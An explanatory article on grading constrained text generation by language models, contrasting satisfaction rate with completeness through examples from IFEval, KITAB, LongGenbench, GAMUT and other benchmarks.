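# Satisfaction rate and completeness: two separate measures of constrained text generation

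## Constrained generation and how it is graded

In constrained text generation, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to answer a request while meeting constraints. The request is what the user wants done, such as writing a summary or listing books. A constraint is a condition that the output, or each item in it, must meet. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from business software, in which a model has to summarize a document (the request, which the paper calls the "core task") in under 100 words (the constraint).

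Xu, Chen and colleagues observe in *ComplexIF* (2026) that users rarely ask for content alone; most also specify something about format, length, style or wording. Programmers who build language models into their software do much the same. For *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty collected about 57,600 prompts from code on GitHub and used a language model to split each prompt into single instructions and label each instruction as central or auxiliary. This distinction is similar, but not identical, to the one between request and constraint.

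*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) by Canaverde and colleagues, takes its constraints from a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. One constraint is that all responses must be snarky. Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints that models tend to meet without being asked. They sampled answers to 100 tasks with no constraint in the prompt, and kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of those answers violated it. Without such a filter, a model can earn points for constraints it would have met by accident.

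The request in a prompt can usually be separated from its constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) represent the request as a task *t* and the constraints as one or more output constraints *c*. In one of their test formats, the user first asks for *t* alone, then, after getting an answer, asks for a rewrite that complies with *c*. Xu and colleagues instead took prompts from older datasets and had a model remove every output requirement, leaving only the underlying task. They dropped prompts that contained only a constraint and no topic.

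### A list and a free text

The list example comes from Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *KITAB*, a dataset of questions about books. One of its queries asks for all the books that Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. The request is to list her books, and the constraint is the date range. Each title passes or fails on its own: *Sula* (1973) belongs in the answer and *Beloved* (1987) does not. Other queries in the dataset constrain the title, which must start or end with a certain letter, have a certain number of words, or contain the name of a person or a city. (Strictly speaking, Abdin and colleagues count the author as a first constraint. But they score authorship separately from the rest, so it is simpler to treat it as part of the request.)

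In free-text generation, a user might ask for an explanation of a technical subject and add, "Do not use any commas in your response." This constraint applies to the whole response, so a single comma breaks it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) appended instructions like this to ordinary questions and tested seven models on them.

The two examples differ in a way that matters for grading. In the book list, the constraint determines what a full answer contains, because changing the decade changes which titles the user wants. The comma rule restricts only the form of the answer, so a good explanation still has to cover the same content.

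Sometimes the two demands conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs more than once. It is hard to see how anyone could write a usable recipe under that rule, since even "the" can appear only once, so a model has to sacrifice either the recipe or the rule. The comma rule is much milder, because English has plenty of ways to avoid commas without leaving anything out.

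Engineers can also enforce some constraints by blocking forbidden tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds its output) while the model writes. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues distinguish this technique, called constrained decoding, from their own setting, in which the model reads the constraint as a plain-language instruction and may not follow it. Most of the benchmarks discussed here also give constraints as instructions, so they have to check whether the model complied, even with rules that software could have enforced.

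### Verifiers

A verifier is a program or judge that decides whether a response meets a constraint. Xu and colleagues write it as a function *v*(*x*, *r*), which takes the conversation *x* and the response *r* and returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. For the comma rule, the function is a line of code that searches the response for a comma. No such line of code can check whether a response keeps the persona of a tour guide, so the verifier is usually a second language model that reads the response and answers yes or no.

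Constraints that a program can check became common in evaluation after Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) released the IFEval benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They argued that human graders are slow and expensive and their verdicts are hard to reproduce, while model judges are biased and make mistakes. Many instructions, such as a request for a funny tone, are also too vague for anyone to grade with confidence. They therefore used only what they called verifiable instructions, which a simple deterministic program can grade. The benchmark has 541 prompts covering 25 types of these instructions, including word counts, required keywords, output in a given language and a ban on commas.

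The approach spread quickly. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues described IFEval as the most popular benchmark of its kind but nearly saturated, with some small models (two billion parameters) scoring above 80%. In response, they introduced 58 new constraint types. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring programs to judges, which are that programmatic checks scale and other researchers can reproduce the results.

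Grading by program has the advantage of reproducibility, because a program returns the same verdict on the same text every time. Xu and colleagues gave the same responses to three judge models and found that a model's score moved by 7.1 percentage points on average depending on the judge, and by as much as 8.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On single verdicts, two judges agreed 94–96% of the time, but much of that agreement would have arisen by chance, since about 90% of the items passed whichever judge was used. After a correction for chance, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53–0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

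Judge models can still grade constraints that programs can't check. Purpura and colleagues used code to check form and a judge model to check meaning, such as whether a text backs up its claims. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83. The experts agreed with each other at 0.94, so the judge was decent but clearly worse than a second human.

Programs make mistakes too, usually because they check the text too literally. Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt that requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, it adds asterisks around it, and a simple text match misses it. They therefore added a second, looser score, for which the program checks eight versions of each response (the original, and versions without asterisks, without the first line, without the last line, and so on) and accepts the response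 if any version passes. This introduces the opposite error, since a response that is over the word limit may pass once the program has deleted a line.

A more serious worry is that ease of checking determines which instructions a test includes. Purpura and colleagues single out IFEval's rule about how often words in all capitals should appear, which a program can easily check but hardly anyone needs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points to instructions that leave no trace in the output, such as telling a model to read each file individually. A program that sees only the final text can check whether it has fewer than 400 words, but not whether the model read the files as instructed.

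A verifier for one constraint checks nothing else in the answer. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. It requests the name, place and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passes. It would also have passed with another name or without the year, because the program only counts words. The word counter works as intended, but a benchmark made up of such checks measures only whether responses satisfy the constraints, not whether they fulfill the rest of the request. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note this gap in IFEval and several of its successors.

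### Precision and recall

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, faced a similar problem long before language models. They settled on measuring both precision, the share of results that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant material that the search returns.

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 letters, of which 50 concern a certain shipwreck. A historian's search returns 40 letters, and 30 of them are about the wreck. Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The 10 irrelevant letters lower the precision, and the 20 missed letters lower the recall. The historian will notice the irrelevant letters when she reads them, but she can't notice the missing ones unless she already knows they exist.

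Plain accuracy, the share of all 10,000 letters that the system sorts correctly into relevant and irrelevant, would be misleading here. A system that returned nothing would be right about 9,950 letters and score 99.5%. The Stanford NLP group's online textbook gives this as the reason to avoid accuracy in search, where irrelevant documents normally make up more than 99.9% of the collection.

Precision and recall are each easy to raise if the other is ignored. Returning the whole archive gives 100% recall but 0.5% precision. Returning one letter that is certainly about the wreck gives 100% precision but 2% recall. How much each measure matters depends on who is searching. In Stanford NLP's examples, someone browsing the web wants a first page of good results and doesn't care about the thousands of other relevant pages, while a paralegal or an intelligence analyst needs nearly everything and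 will accept many irrelevant results to get it.

### Three answers to one query

The same choice arises when a language model produces the list. Imagine an author who has published 20 books, 8 of them in the 1970s. A user asks for her novels from that decade and gets one of three answers. (All 20 books are novels, to keep things simple.)

| | Titles given | Hers, from the 1970s | Hers, from another decade | Not hers |
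|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Answer C | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Every title in Answer A qualifies, but half of the novels the user asked for are missing, and the user can't tell this from the answer. Answer B includes all 8, along with 8 others that the user did not want. Answer C falls between the two, but two of its titles are by somebody else or may not exist, a kind of error that neither of the other answers contains.

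Someone who wants a 1970s novel to read on holiday should prefer A, since any title on the list will do. A librarian compiling a bibliography should probably prefer B, because she can look up 16 publication dates and cross out the wrong ones in a few minutes. With A, she would have to search the catalogue for the four missing novels, and she might not suspect that any were missing. It is harder to think of a user who would prefer C, although it has more of the right novels than A and fewer wrong titles than B. A grader who only checks each title's date would rank A first, while one who only counts how many of the 8 novels appear would choose B.

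In October 2023, Abdin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, defined two measures for constrained generation. Their dataset has about 13,000 queries on more than 600 authors and stores the full list of qualifying books for each query, so a program can check for missing titles as well as wrong ones. For each answer, they computed the share of listed titles that meet the constraint and the share of qualifying books that the answer includes, which they called completeness. In September 2024, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, a Microsoft Research team that shares a member with the first, reported both measures for nine models in *EUREKA*, a broader evaluation. They called the first measure "satisfaction rate" and noted that it is similar to precision and that completeness is similar to recall.

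## Satisfaction rate: how much of the output meets the constraints

The satisfaction rate is the share of a model's output that meets the constraints. Benchmarks can calculate it differently, because the unit they count can be an item in a list, a check of a response against one constraint, or a whole response.

### Three units

Answer C in the table above lists 6 of the author's 1970s novels, 2 of her novels from another decade and 2 titles that aren't hers. If the user had also asked for a numbered list without commas, and the answer complied, the prompt would have three constraints (dates, numbering and commas). Answer C would meet the last two and break the date rule.

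| Name of the rate | What the grader divides | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Item rate | items that meet the constraint ÷ all items | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Per-constraint rate | constraints met ÷ all constraints | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| All-constraints rate | responses that meet every constraint ÷ all responses | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% |

For a prompt with *k* constraints, let *v*ᵢ be 1 if the verifier judges that the response meets constraint *i*, and 0 otherwise. The per-constraint rate for one response is (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) ÷ *k*. The all-constraints rate uses the product *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ, which is 1 only if every constraint holds. The benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its responses.

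The overall satisfaction rate depends on how answers are combined. Answer A had 4 qualifying titles out of 4, and Answer B had 8 out of 16. Averaging their item rates gives 75%, but pooling their titles gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. Abdin and colleagues compute the rate for each query and then average, so a short list counts as much as a long one.

A score named for constraints may count whole responses instead. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 had an average "constraint satisfaction rate" of 50.9%, based on a program that gives each response a single true-or-false verdict. One of the tasks is to write a 10-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math". A 10-word sentence with "soft" and "beach" in the right places but "math" in ninth place meets three of the four conditions and scores zero.

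### Irrelevant items in the denominator

For book lists, Abdin and colleagues sort the titles into three groups. Satisfying titles are by the named author and meet the constraint, unsatisfying titles are by the author but break it, and irrelevant titles are by someone else or don't exist. The three shares always add up to 1:

*p*(satisfying) + *p*(unsatisfying) + *p*(irrelevant) = 1

For Answer C, this is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2. The satisfaction rate is the satisfying share, so irrelevant titles lower it. A grader could also leave irrelevant titles out of the denominator and measure what share of the author's own books meets the constraint. Answer C would then score 6 out of 8, or 75%, instead of 60%.

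Excluding irrelevant titles can raise the satisfaction rate considerably. When GPT-4 had to answer from memory in 2023, 51% of its titles were satisfying, 24% unsatisfying and 26% irrelevant (figures are rounded). Without the irrelevant titles, its rate would have been about 68%. The increase varied by constraint. GPT-4 scored 50% when titles had to start with a certain letter and 46% when they had to fall in a range of years, but 41% of the titles were irrelevant in the first case and only 21% in the second. Without those titles, the rates are roughly 85% and 58%. GPT-4 was fairly good at picking titles with the right first letter, but many of them were not the author's books. With dates, it more often listed real books from the wrong years.

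The narrower denominator is useful for this kind of diagnosis, but it would make a poor main score. If Answer C contained 20 more invented titles, it would still score 75% by that method, while its ordinary item rate would drop from 60% to 20%.

### Several constraints in one prompt

Prompts in IFEval contain at most three constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark for testing models with more. Each prompt combines a topic with 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checks every constraint. Vasileva tested 15 models. The main results leave out prompts whose constraints contradict each other, since no model could pass them.

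Averaged over prompts of all lengths, some models met about 45% of individual constraints but satisfied every constraint on only about 12% of prompts. On prompts with eight constraints, models on average met 40.7% of individual constraints and satisfied all eight on 5.7% of prompts.

Most of this gap is arithmetic. If a model meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The exceptions were mostly pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

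This multiplication doesn't work on an average over many models. Raising 0.407 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva measured, probably because the average mixes easy constraints with hard ones and strong models with weak ones. GPT-5.5 still passed at least half of the prompts with six constraints, while 12 of the 15 models had dropped below half by three constraints.

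A reader can't calculate the all-constraints rate from the per-constraint rate without knowing how the failures overlap. If a model meets each of two constraints 80% of the time, it may meet both anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. Models can also rank differently on the two rates, as this selection from Vasileva's results shows.

| Model | Per-constraint rate | All-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
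| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eleventh of the 15 models by the per-constraint rate and third by the all-constraints rate. DeepSeek's two rates are identical, which is odd because at any fixed number of constraints above one, they can match only if each response passes every constraint or none. Weighting probably explains this. A prompt with 12 constraints adds 12 verdicts to the per-constraint rate but only one to the all-constraints rate, so a model that does badly on prompts with many constraints loses more on the per-constraint rate. Comparing models at the same number of constraints avoids this problem. DeepSeek also did better when allowed more output tokens, so its low scores partly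 reflect a length limit.

Vasileva considers the all-constraints rate the relevant one for deployed systems, since all the constraints have to hold at once. This is clearly right when other software reads the output and one error stops that software from working, but less clear when a person gets a good summary that follows seven formatting rules and misses one. The per-constraint rate counts the seven and, broken down by type, shows developers which rules the model tends to break.

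### Strict and loose scores

IFEval computes both kinds of rate twice, once with strict checking of the response exactly as written and once with the looser checking described above, which gives four scores for the same responses. In the original tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict checking and met 85.4% of individual constraints under loose checking. For PaLM 2 S, a weaker model, the same two scores were 43.1% and 59.1%. Most of the gap between each model's two scores comes from counting individual constraints instead of whole prompts, since loose checking alone added only 2 to 4 points.

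The best IFEval scores are now so high that they hardly separate the leading models. In May 2026, the top twelve models listed on LMMarketCap scored between 91.0% and 93.5%, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 in front. LMMarketCap is a weak source because it collects scores from elsewhere.

IFBench, the successor by Pyatkin and colleagues, has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and uses the same strict and loose checks. In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on it. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Some of this rise may come from training on similar constraints.

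Models with strong general ability don't always score high on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, reported in May that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and the leading Claude models 54–59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of Artificial Analysis's broader index.

Small differences in IFBench scores mean little. Xu and colleagues calculate that with 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.6 points. By the same calculation, the interval at 83% is about ±4 points, so the three leaders are effectively tied. Scores also depend on which version a developer reports. Liquid AI publishes the loose all-constraints rate, averaged over five attempts per prompt, which isn't comparable with another company's strict score.

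### Near misses, duplicates and refusals

Suppose a user asks for exactly 50 words and gets 48. The response fails in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, though the program also records a partial score of 0.96. Abdin and colleagues are more lenient with their counting constraint, and if a title should have four words, they also accept three or five.

Partial scores can make results look much better than pass rates do. For a constraint on repeated words, Vasileva reports an average partial score of 78.6% but a pass rate of only 28.4%. However, a strict check can fail a response for being two words short, which few readers would care about. The best solution is probably to state the tolerance in the prompt ("between 45 and 55 words") and check it strictly, so that the model and the grader use the same rule.

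Duplicates can distort the item rate. A list that gives *Sula* ten times and one wrong title would score 10 out of 11, or 91%, if the grader counted every line. Abdin and colleagues merge titles that match the same book, which lowers the score to 1 out of 2. Invented titles match no book, so their method counts two spellings of the same invented title as two irrelevant items.

A refusal can have a perfect satisfaction rate. If the constraints are to use no commas and stay under 100 words, "I cannot help with that." meets both. It would fail a constraint that requires something to be present, such as a keyword or three paragraphs. When the task is to list books, a refusal contains no items, so the item rate is 0 ÷ 0 and the benchmark needs a separate rule for empty answers.

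Vasileva found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused on about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, while the Llama models and Grok refused on less than 1% of theirs. These refusals counted as failures because they broke at least one constraint. If the prompts had contained only a comma rule, the same refusals would have passed.

One remedy is to check basic requirements first. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered language models, describes an evaluation that gives a response zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever other rules it follows. This catches gibberish, but a polite refusal in the right language would presumably pass these checks.

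Models that don't refuse can also meet a constraint in an empty way. One constraint in Vasileva's benchmark requires code blocks, which are sections of text between special markers. In 82.4% of the responses that passed, the model wrote the markers with nothing between them. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 100%.

### When the decoder enforces the constraint

Developers use constrained decoding mostly to generate JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, such as an invoice's date and total. A JSON schema specifies which fields the output must have and what type of value goes in each.

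As *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes, the software compares the output so far with the schema before each new token and blocks any token that would break the schema. If the schema requires a price to be a number, the model can write 4.98 but not $4.98.

In theory, this gives a satisfaction rate of 100%. In practice, the software supports only some features of the schema language. Geng and colleagues tested six systems on about 10,000 real schemas and measured how many schemas each system accepted and for how many it then produced valid output. On a difficult set from GitHub, OpenAI's system accepted only 9% of the schemas but produced valid output for all of those. Guidance, an open-source system, accepted 60% and produced valid output for 41% of the full set, or 69% of what it accepted. So OpenAI had the better rate and Guidance handled over four times as many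 schemas. (The systems ran on different models, so this is not an exact comparison.)

A system may also accept a schema and then enforce it incorrectly. *DConstrain* (2026) identifies 124 schemas for which another system, XGrammar, allowed JSON that violated the original schema. The search covered only schemas that had already caused problems, so it gives no overall error rate. Because such errors occur, a grader should still validate the finished output.

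When enforcement works, every model scores 100% and the satisfaction rate no longer distinguishes a good answer from a bad one. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. The models each produced valid output on 11 to 14 tasks without enforcement and on all 14 with it. One task called for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, but its output was valid because the schema required just one action. Another model included both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

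Enforcement improved some answers, mainly by correcting prices that models had written as text instead of numbers. But it helps only where the format was the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a schema changed the share of correct requests by 0.0 points for models that already produced valid requests to other software. For Qwen3-8B, which often got the format wrong, adding a schema raised the share of valid output by 15.5 points but the share of correct requests by only 5.5.

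Larger models show the same gap even when the schema is only part of the prompt. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models passages of text and asked them to extract certain facts as JSON. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and it got every field right in 46.9% of its responses. Some of these errors are only differences in wording, because "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American". Still, a schema check would have missed real differences between models. GPT-5 followed the schema slightly more often than GLM-4.7 (98.3% against 96.5%) but returned a fully correct answer much less often (39.8% against 50.8%).

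## Completeness: how much of the wanted answer is there

Completeness is the share of what an answer should contain that it does contain. To calculate it, a grader needs a reference set *R*, which lists the items or facts that belong in the answer. If *Y* is the set of items the model gave, then

completeness = items in both *R* and *Y* ÷ items in *R*

In the example with three answers, the author published 8 novels in the 1970s, so *R* has 8 members. Answer A names 4 of them, so its completeness is 50%. Answer B has a completeness of 100% and Answer C has 75%.

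The denominator comes from the reference, so wrong titles don't lower completeness. Answer B's 8 novels from other decades don't reduce its score, and 800 wouldn't either. Naming the same novel twice doesn't raise the score, and an empty answer scores 0%.

Completeness is easy to calculate from a good reference, but finding one is often difficult. The reference can be a closed list of correct items, the parts a prompt prescribes, the facts in an answer written without the constraint, or a rubric of points a good answer must cover.

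### A closed list of correct items

A closed list suits requests with a definite set of right answers, such as an author's books or the countries that border France. Completeness is then the share of that set the model found, and a program can compute it if it can match different spellings of the same item.

The reference list may have gaps or errors, as some lists in *KITAB* do. Suppose the list for the 1970s novels omits 2 of the 8. Answer A names 4 of the 8, so its true completeness is 50%. If all 4 of its titles are on the shortened list, it scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the list omits 2 of them, it scores 2 out of 6, or 33%, and the grader may also count those 2 correct novels as wrong.

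If the gaps in the catalogue are random, the errors they cause in measured completeness cancel out over many queries. But the catalogue and the language model are likely to miss the same obscure books, which makes measured completeness too high.

### Parts that the prompt prescribes

Some prompts state exactly which parts the answer needs, so nobody has to research the reference. For example, if a prompt asks for a diary with one entry for each week of 2018, the reference is 52 entries.

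*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a model must write a diary, a year of menus, a skyscraper design or a city plan, and some requirements apply only to particular entries. In a 100-floor building, for example, floor 34 might need a gym, floors 1 to 9 a shopping mall, and every tenth floor from the 20th a small garden. The short version of each task calls for about 16,000 tokens and the long version for about 32,000.

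The benchmark has a separate completion rate, which is the number of parts written divided by the number requested. This matters because a model that stops early cannot meet the requirements for the parts it didn't write. For example, if it stops at floor 30, it cannot put the gym on floor 34 as required.

The two other scores, STIC-1 and STIC-2, both count the requirements that the model met. STIC-1 leaves out the requirements for parts the model didn't write, while STIC-2 counts them as failures. The paper illustrates this with a three-floor building. Floor 1 needs a coffee shop and a reception desk, and every floor needs a washroom, which makes five requirements. The model describes only two floors, with a coffee shop and a washroom on the first and a washroom on the second.

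| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 2 floors written ÷ 3 requested | 67% |
| STIC-1 | 3 requirements met ÷ 4 on the written floors | 75% |
| STIC-2 | 3 requirements met ÷ 5 in total | 60% |

STIC-1 is therefore a satisfaction rate for the text that exists. STIC-2 mixes satisfaction with completeness, and the two can point in opposite directions.

| Model and task length | Completion rate | STIC-1 | STIC-2 |
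|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, 16,000 tokens | 94.3% | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-72B, 32,000 tokens | 66.2% | 34.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, 16,000 tokens | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o, 16,000 tokens | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B, 32,000 tokens | 7.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% |

On the longer task, Qwen2-72B scored higher on STIC-1 but lower on STIC-2, because it wrote only two thirds of the parts. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini on STIC-1 but lower on STIC-2, because it often wrote a few sample entries instead of the full document. Phi-3.5 had the highest STIC-1 of any model on the long tasks, although it wrote only 7% of the parts. Stopping early may raise a model's STIC-1, because Wu and colleagues found that models follow requirements less well as the output grows, especially beyond 4,000 tokens.

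The benchmark's overall score is the completion rate multiplied by STIC-2, which penalizes missing parts twice because STIC-2 already counts them as failures. Small differences between models are unreliable, since the paper gives Qwen2-7B a STIC-1 of 23.3% in its main results and 27.9% in an appendix, apparently for the same task length.

A completion rate measures whether the parts are present, not whether they are any good. A diary with 52 weekly entries counts as complete even if the entry for week 30 copies week 29. About 45% of the long outputs contained significant repetition.

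The choice of score can also change whether a training method appears to help or harm. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of better and worse passages from long texts. After this training, the completion rate of one model, LongWriter-Qwen, rose from 58.7% to 85.0% on the 32,000-token tasks, and its STIC-2 rose from 18.9% to 24.3%, but its STIC-1 fell from 33.6% to 29.9%.

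Newer models also lose their place in long tasks. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, gave models long lists of simple jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting identifiers, and required one output record for each input record. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven models that completed the full test, got 90.9% of the records exactly right when input and output together took about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it got 55.4% right, and 17.1% of its documents had no errors. The researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the models might do better in normal use.

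In this test, a missing record and a wrong record both score zero, so the score measures completeness and correctness together. The effect of an omission also depends on how the program matches records. If the records are numbered, the program can find each one, and an omission loses credit for only that record. Otherwise, the program matches outputs by position, so a single omission near the start can make hundreds of later records count as wrong.

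Willette and colleagues left out closed models, such as those behind commercial chatbots, because in pilot runs these models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. That makes the results harder to generalize, since a completeness score should count stopping early as a failure.

### An answer without the constraint

Free text usually has no list of correct items to grade against. To measure how much content is lost under a comma ban, a grader can ask the model the same question with and without the ban and use the facts in the unrestricted answer as the reference. Completeness is then the share of those facts that also appear in the restricted answer. This method works for almost any question and doesn't need an expert to write a reference.

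An unconstrained baseline is only as good a reference as the model that produced it. Suppose the baseline contains 12 facts, 2 of them false. A constrained answer that keeps the 10 true facts and drops the 2 false ones is scored as 83% complete, although it has lost nothing of value. Adding a correct fact that the baseline lacked would not raise its score.

The scores measure only how much each model loses under the constraint, not which model gives fuller answers. A weak model with 2 facts in its baseline gets 100% by repeating both, while a strong model that keeps 15 of 20 facts gets 75%.

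Even that requires a control, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. If two unconstrained answers to the same question share only 80% of their facts, a score of 78% under the comma ban is little evidence that the ban made the answer less complete.

### A rubric of what a good answer must cover

A rubric lists the points a good answer should contain, whichever model writes it. This allows comparisons between models, but somebody has to decide which points to include.

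The simplest rubric is a checklist of separate facts, but this fails when the facts depend on one another. For example, an answer could give every step of a recipe in the wrong order and still pass every check. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark designed to deal with this problem. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question, about a photograph of a plate of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

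Each rubric first describes how the facts fit together. Fixed rules then turn this description into about 15 yes-or-no checks per question, which a judge model can grade one by one.

| Type of content | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The name of the dish | One check |
| Strict list | Its core ingredients | One check for each item |
| Flexible list | Dishes that use a certain ingredient | "At least *N* of the following", plus credit for more |
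| Process | How an object reached its modern form | One check for each step, plus one for the order |
| Relationship | How one option compares with another | One check for the other option, plus one for each point of comparison |

A rubric for a list or process can also check whether the answer mentions an overall pattern. For example, if cooks make a dish with several kinds of meat, the rubric may require the answer to mention that the meat is always red. Only 2% of the questions had rubrics made up entirely of single facts.

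GAMUT handles dependence by adding checks for order, comparison and pattern. The judge still grades every check separately, so a model can lose several points for one mistake. For example, a model that misidentifies a dish will probably get the ingredients wrong too. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions as text that named the subject, every model's score rose by 7 to 22 points.

The GAMUT score is not a pure measure of completeness, because it penalizes false statements. A check that the answer meets is worth 1 point, a partly met check 0.5, a missing point 0 and a contradicted point −2. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* as the numbers of met, partly met, missing and contradicted checks, the score is

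(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) ÷ (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets 6 checks out of 10 and omits the other 4 scores 60%. If it contradicts one of those 4 instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4 ÷ 11, or 36%. The benchmark calculates this score separately for critical, valuable and background points and combines the three results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The penalty for contradicting the rubric affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 met more of the checks than Claude Opus 4.8 (49.2% against 45.3%), but Opus 4.8 has the higher score (53.1% against 50.5%), mainly because it contradicted the rubric half as often. Opus 4.6 would probably have ranked higher on completeness alone.

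Omission is still the main problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%, but omitted 29.2% of the points and contradicted 4.1%. GPT-5.4 omitted 42.0% and contradicted 4.5%.

A rubric can be biased towards what its author thinks is important. In GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, judged the answers and ranked first. Favoritism by the judge is unlikely, because Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models in the same order when it was the judge instead. However, both judges used the same rubrics, which may favor facts that Gemini models tend to mention. People revised the drafts, which should have reduced this bias but may not have removed it.

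### Length, quality and helpfulness

A long answer can be incomplete. A 400-word history of skating that leaves out the year doesn't fully answer IFEval's ice rink question, while the four words "John Gamgee, London, 1876" do.

Response quality, a judge's rating of how well a response answers the request, is another separate measure. He, Yang and colleagues asked a group of older models for texts with 100 sections in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), and a judge model rated the quality of the models' stories.

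| Model | Average sections written | Average words | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 176 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 1,198 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 1,854 | 84.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 45 | 6,320 | 66.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest quality score although it wrote about 4% of the sections, presumably because the judge rated only the text that was there. LongWriter-8B wrote the most and had the lowest quality score. He and colleagues report that highly variable outputs like LongWriter's usually either stopped too soon or became repetitive.

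Some models stopped after, say, 10 sections out of 40, while others wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last one. Checking only for the final section would miss the skipped sections, so a completeness check has to look for every section.

Quality ratings may partly measure completeness. The *LongDPO* experiments used a benchmark that scores length and quality separately. Its quality rating covers breadth and depth as well as clarity and reading experience, so a well-written answer with gaps can get the same rating as a clumsy but complete one.

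Helpfulness depends on what the user wants. Someone with a dripping tap needs the step that will fix it, and a complete survey of tap designs would get in the way. Completeness measures helpfulness well only when the reference contains what the user wants and little else.

### When coverage is the constraint

If a user asks for a sentence with the words "dog", "run" and "field", the list of required words is both the constraint and the reference set. "The dog slept in the field" contains two of the three words, so its completeness is 2 out of 3. If each word counts as a separate constraint, the per-constraint rate is the same as the completeness.

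The only remaining choice is whether to count words or whole responses. Mousavi and Termehchy counted both in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (2023). They gave Llama-2, an early open model, sets of three to five keywords and accepted inflected forms such as "dogs". With two worked examples in the prompt, the model used 76.7% of the keywords on average but included the whole set in only 38.7% of its sentences.

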